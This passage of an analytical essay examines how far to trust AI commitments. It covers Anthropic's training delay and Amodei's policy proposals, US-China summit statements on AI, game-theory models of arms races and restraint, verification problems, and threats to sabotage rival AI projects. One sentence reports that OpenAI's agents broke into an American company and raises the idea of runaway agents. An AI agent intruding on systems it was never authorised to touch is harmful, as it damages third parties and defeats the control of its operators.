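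The law gives readers more reason to trust some parts of Amodei's essay than others. Nobody can sue him over his opinion that the industry should slow down. But if Anthropic had invented the six-week delay, shareholders could argue that it had misled them about what it had done. The law is looser about plans, especially those that come with warnings, so it gives readers less reason to trust the 14-day wait, which Anthropic can end because it is an experiment.

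The date when Anthropic decided on the delay would help to show how much it thought the delay mattered to its business. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay as news on 30 November. If Anthropic had decided on it before selling shares, and it mattered greatly to the business, the company would generally have had to tell buyers at the time. It may have made the decision later. Or its lawyers may have thought that a six-week slip in one training run would not matter much to investors, which would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's phrase "very substantial".

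Investors did not seem alarmed by the essay, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it, according to Parekh. One morning's price is weak evidence, because the shares had been volatile and the essay contained several announcements. But if investors reward a company for slowing down, even a lab that cares only about its share price has a reason to slow down, so observers can infer less about its motives from the delay.

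Shareholders also have little power to reverse the policy. Fortune reported that under the October filing, the founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. They would therefore find it hard to blame the stock market if Anthropic cut the delay short.

### Rules that might suit the leaders

In September, Amodei acknowledged that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to benefit the companies those rules are supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that slows everyone could make it harder for a newcomer to overtake the leaders.

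But some of Amodei's proposals would do little to protect Anthropic. They apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small developers would be exempt. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. A company trying to capture its regulator would usually want the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei on both, but still thought Anthropic's standard of safety was "woefully inadequate".

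Holding these positions carries little risk while no bill before Congress would impose them. If such a bill advances, Anthropic's lobbyists will have to decide whether to defend the parts that expose the company to stricter state laws and lawsuits. Anyone can then compare the amendments the lobbyists support with what Amodei wrote.

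## What the United States and China say to each other about AI

American labs can slow down together only while they stay ahead of China. Much of what they propose therefore depends on whether Washington and Beijing can believe each other. Nobody can sue Donald Trump or Xi Jinping over what they say after a summit, whereas investors can sue a company that lies in a share offering. Each government also writes its own account of what the two agreed.

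### Two accounts of the same meeting

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* quotes this wording from the White House, and China's account had the same sentence. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 talks began, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

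The promise did little to constrain either country, because neither is known to want a computer to launch its missiles, and neither can inspect the other's launch procedures. But observers could learn a little about China from it, because the United States, Britain and France had made a similar statement about their own weapons in 2022, and China had not joined them.

Official talks on AI started in Geneva in May 2024 but lapsed when Trump returned to office. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would start talking about AI again. China's foreign ministry confirmed this within days, The Standard reported. Xi made a state visit to Washington in September, and the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

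An observer can sort the results by comparing the two governments' statements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) describes both sides' accounts for November.

| Subject | American version | Chinese version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
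| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use them | The same | Both published it |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Next exchange "by November" | Next exchange "in November" | Both published it |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Both published it |
| Name of the technology, September 2026 | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | Still "artificial intelligence" | American claim that China's own text does not follow |
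| Principles, November 2026 | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | AI must stay "always under human control" | Each side used its own phrase |
| Military AI, November 2026 | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Nothing in writing | American claim only |

A text that both governments publish is better evidence than a claim by one of them, because each has accepted wording that the other can quote back. They may still disagree about what the wording means. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two accounts of the May summit and found that both governments claimed "stability" but meant different things by it.

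The report of the military agreement comes from Bessent's television interview on 20 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America noted that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Bessent also described two different rules. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target would break the first rule, but it might not break the second if its strike didn't count as a major action.

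China's silence counts against the claim, because China had quickly confirmed what Bessent announced in May. To use invented numbers, suppose an observer starts out 70% sure that Xi agreed to what Bessent described. If China would put a real agreement in writing 80% of the time, and an exaggerated one 10% of the time, its silence should lower that figure to about 34%. China may have had other reasons to say nothing, such as not wanting to bind its military in public. Xi probably did say something about human control, as he had in September, but it is much less clear whether he accepted a rule for the Chinese military.

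The American side of the bargain is also doubtful. In February the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. The department may have objected only to a supplier setting the limit, but since Shenzhen it has not published a stricter limit of its own matching Bessent's description.

### From "hoax" to guardrails

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. In Shenzhen he went further and spoke of guardrails shared with Xi.

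His position changed less than these remarks suggest. A president can think the risk of extinction is a hoax and still want rules against AI-assisted cyberattacks. His officials had also been more open to an agreement than he sounded. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue of his presidency. Anyone who had taken the word "hoax" to mean that the United States would not talk to China about AI would have been proved wrong within ten days.

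Trump was probably speaking to different audiences. In September, just after several of the best-known people in the industry had asked for a slowdown, he used the word "hoax" to tell investors and his supporters that he would not impose one. He made the remark about guardrails around the time of the midterm elections, when he had reason to reassure voters who worried about AI. He was also telling China that American restraint would depend on Chinese restraint. After Shenzhen, he could present the guardrails as a deal he had won from Xi.

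On the day he met Xi, Trump also told other foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two presidents' positions. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already written in September that dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The administration seems willing to make a limited deal with China but not to join a worldwide regime. Its opposition to a worldwide regime is the most believable part of its message, because it repeated that position to foreign governments that wanted to hear the opposite.

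Xi was also speaking to other countries. China signed AI partnerships with 28 of them at a conference in July, according to Asia Times, and talk of safety and cooperation helps it look like the more responsible power. A country that is behind would also gain from rules that hold back the leader. But *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reports that Xi, like Trump, rebuffed calls to slow AI development. If Xi had wanted only to hold back the Americans, he would have had reason to welcome those calls.

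### Chips, data centres and the incident channel

The United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) found that even chips Washington had agreed to license were still not reaching China in September.

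Export controls reduce American chipmakers' sales, and China can retaliate, for instance by withholding rare earths. Washington's willingness to accept these harms is good evidence that it wants to keep its lead. The controls are much weaker evidence of what it would do with that lead. A government that planned to dominate China would restrict chips, but one that wanted enough of a lead to develop AI carefully would be about as likely to do so.

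Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They also thought that further curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. On this reading, China sees the offer to talk as a sign of American weakness and the curbs as a sign of hostility, so neither reassures it.

Spending on data centres is a better guide to what each country could do if talks failed than to what its government intends. In the United States, private companies do most of this spending and would do it under almost any foreign policy. Epoch AI estimated in November that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest in the United States. With a gap that large, American promises of restraint matter more to China than Chinese promises do to the United States.

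The incident channel could become the best evidence of cooperation, but there is no public sign that either government has used it. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. A channel is useful even between governments that distrust each other completely, because a runaway AI agent can look like a deliberate attack. OpenAI's agents broke into an American company in July. If they had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Washington would have badly needed a quick way to explain what had happened.

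A government that regularly uses the channel to report its own accidents is probably sincere about preventing a crisis, because such reports would be embarrassing and might reveal what its models can do. Complaints about the other government's accidents are weaker evidence of sincerity, since any government would make them. The reports may stay secret, in which case only the two governments will learn from them.

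### How a small fear can make everyone race

Like the two labs in the stag hunt, two countries may race only because each suspects the other will. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström show how little suspicion is enough to cause a race, and when talk can help.

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race. Racing lowers a country's payoff by *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and each country knows only its own *c*. The table shows one country's payoffs.

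| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −12 |
| **Race** | 0.1 − *c* | −*c* |

A country whose cost is below 0.1 races whatever its rival does. Only 1% of countries are committed racers like this, and the rest would prefer that nobody raced.

A country that holds back has a 1% chance of losing 12 and gives up a gain of 0.1 that it would almost certainly have made. Racing is therefore better for any country whose cost is below about 0.22. That raises the chance of facing a racer to 2.2%, which makes racing better for countries with costs up to 0.36, and so on. Fear of facing a racer eventually leads every country to race, although 99% of them would have liked to avoid it.

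The fear spreads this far because being caught unprepared is so damaging. If *F*(*c*) is the share of countries whose cost of racing is below *c*, and *d* is the loss from holding back while the rival races, everyone races when *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every *c*. If *d* were 5 instead of 12, the fear would stop spreading with only about 2% of countries racing.

Baliga and Sjöström then let each country send a message before choosing, with no penalty for what it says. They construct an equilibrium in which the most aggressive and most peaceful countries both sound conciliatory, while a group in between sounds hostile. In the example, about 15% of countries race after sounding conciliatory, 5% sound hostile, and 80% sound conciliatory and mean it. If only one country sounds hostile, both race.

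Committed racers and peaceful countries both avoid hostile words, the former because they want their rivals to be unprepared and the latter because they have too much to lose from a race. The countries in between are nervous enough to prefer a predictable race to the risk of a surprise, so they use hostile words and thereby identify themselves. Fear can then no longer spread through them, and the peaceful 80% can safely hold back when they hear conciliatory words.

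In this example, the chance that both countries hold back rises from zero to about 63% when they can talk. If the gain from racing alone falls to 0.01, so that only one country in a thousand is a committed racer, the chance rises to about 85%. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race becomes very unlikely if committed racers are rare enough. When committed racers make up 10% of countries in the example, no equilibrium of this kind exists. Even when one exists, the countries must expect each other's words to mean something, because there is always also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which they ignore what the other says.

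The result gives an observer two reasons for caution about the summits. First, both a peaceful government and the most dangerous kind would use conciliatory language, so hearing it from Trump or Xi doesn't show which kind is speaking. Second, if leaders come to believe that winning the AI race would bring lasting dominance, the gain from racing alone rises above 0.1. Many more governments then become committed racers, and talk stops working when it is most needed.

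### Promising not to exploit a decisive lead

The United States might promise not to use its AI to destroy or subjugate its rivals even if it wins the race. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask when China or another adversary should believe this promise. They adapt Fearon's signalling games, in which a state proves that it is willing to fight. In their version, the state wants to prove that it will hold back.

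In the model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival waits, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose each side would lose 20 points in a war, and an aggressive United States would gain 50 points from exploiting the advantage, while a restrained one would gain nothing.

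Paying money up front cannot show whether the United States is restrained or aggressive. A restrained United States would pay up to 20 to avoid a war. An aggressive one would pay up to 70, because it would avoid the war and then gain 50 from dominance, so it could match any payment a restrained one would make. In Kydd's model, giving up tanks worked as a signal for Gorbachev because an aggressor would have needed them more. Losing money would matter little to an aggressor about to gain overwhelming power. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

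Tying hands can work, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 50, which is as much as an aggressive government would gain from breaking it. Both types would then make the promise and keep it, so the rival would learn nothing about American intentions but would not need to. In the model, the two types act differently only if an aggressive government is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight early than bind itself.

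Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary audience costs could be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would be unable to punish a state that dominated them. They prefer a reducible cost, such as keeping a large share of American AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They acknowledge that this is far from anything Washington would accept today. Losing the chips might also seem trivial to a country that advanced AI had made much richer, and a later government may have to keep the promise.

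Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive lead. Suppose the rival would lose 200 if it were subjugated and 20 if it went to war, and it sees a 30% chance that the United States would exploit a decisive lead. If it is sure that the lead is coming, its expected loss from waiting is 60, so it prefers war. If it sees only a 50% chance that such a lead is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, its expected loss from waiting is 15, so it waits. Because the expected losses from war and waiting are then so close, even modest reassurance can matter. Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but they think that regular meetings give some evidence of intentions and show whether those intentions are changing.

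The summit texts contain no promise of restraint in this sense. Bessent's rule would stop an AI system from starting a major attack by itself, but it would do little to reassure a Chinese official who fears that American leaders would order one.

### Inspections that show too much

Inspectors might persuade a rival if neither words nor money can. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) explains why states seldom let them in. An agreement needs enough monitoring to prove that each side is complying, but the same monitoring can expose secrets that help a rival attack. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the disarmament of Iraq after the Gulf War, in great-power competition before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. Iraq had reason to fear that inspectors' findings would help the United States choose targets.

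Suppose inspectors need to see 60% of a country's programme to have a good chance of catching a cheat, but the country becomes dangerously exposed once they have seen 40%. Then no agreement is possible, even if both countries are sincere. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it seems.

Inspections would probably reveal more secrets about AI than they did about the missiles that Gorbachev let Americans count. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build a better one, but someone who checks what a new model can do, or how a lab trained it, may learn exactly what a competitor wants to know. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from a published report for this reason, even though METR is not a foreign government. Counting chips and measuring data centres' electricity use would reveal less, but it would also be weaker evidence of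 compliance, because a country could make forbidden progress by finding better training methods.

Technology could make more agreements possible. A country could tolerate more verification if a device confirmed the size of a training run without revealing its contents. Funding the development of such devices is better evidence that a government wants an agreement than another statement about human control, because a government that planned to cheat would not want the devices to exist.

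### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Governments could also try to restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres. Because each state would foresee this, none would try. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed.

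Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that states already have the means to do this, so the arrangement describes the present situation as well as a policy. But no government appears to have made such a threat publicly. A leader can drop an unspoken threat without embarrassment, but rivals have to guess what would trigger an attack and could cross a line they don't know exists.

The danger of retaliation is the main reason to doubt the threat of sabotage. Suppose China expects to lose 100 units if the United States achieves dominance and 30 if the United States retaliates, and that sabotage would halve the chance of American dominance. If China puts that chance at 40%, sabotage reduces its expected loss by 20, which is less than it would lose from retaliation, so the threat is a bluff. Sabotage becomes worthwhile only when the chance of dominance is above 60%. By then the project may be too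 advanced to stop, and the Americans may have copied the model to other sites.

China would also have to know how close the Americans were. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not a better training method, and even specialists inside a lab find progress hard to measure. A state could start a needless war if it overestimated its rival, and would act too late if it underestimated it. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is, and that Hendrycks and his co-authors are among those who think it most likely.

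The threat must also meet Schelling's condition that complying prevents the punishment. An American government that expected sabotage whatever it did would have no reason to slow down, and good reason to hide its best projects and finish them sooner. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want states to agree in advance on what would provoke an attack and to let rivals see enough of their data centres to avoid mistakes. That would again require the inspections that Coe and Vaynman find so hard to arrange.
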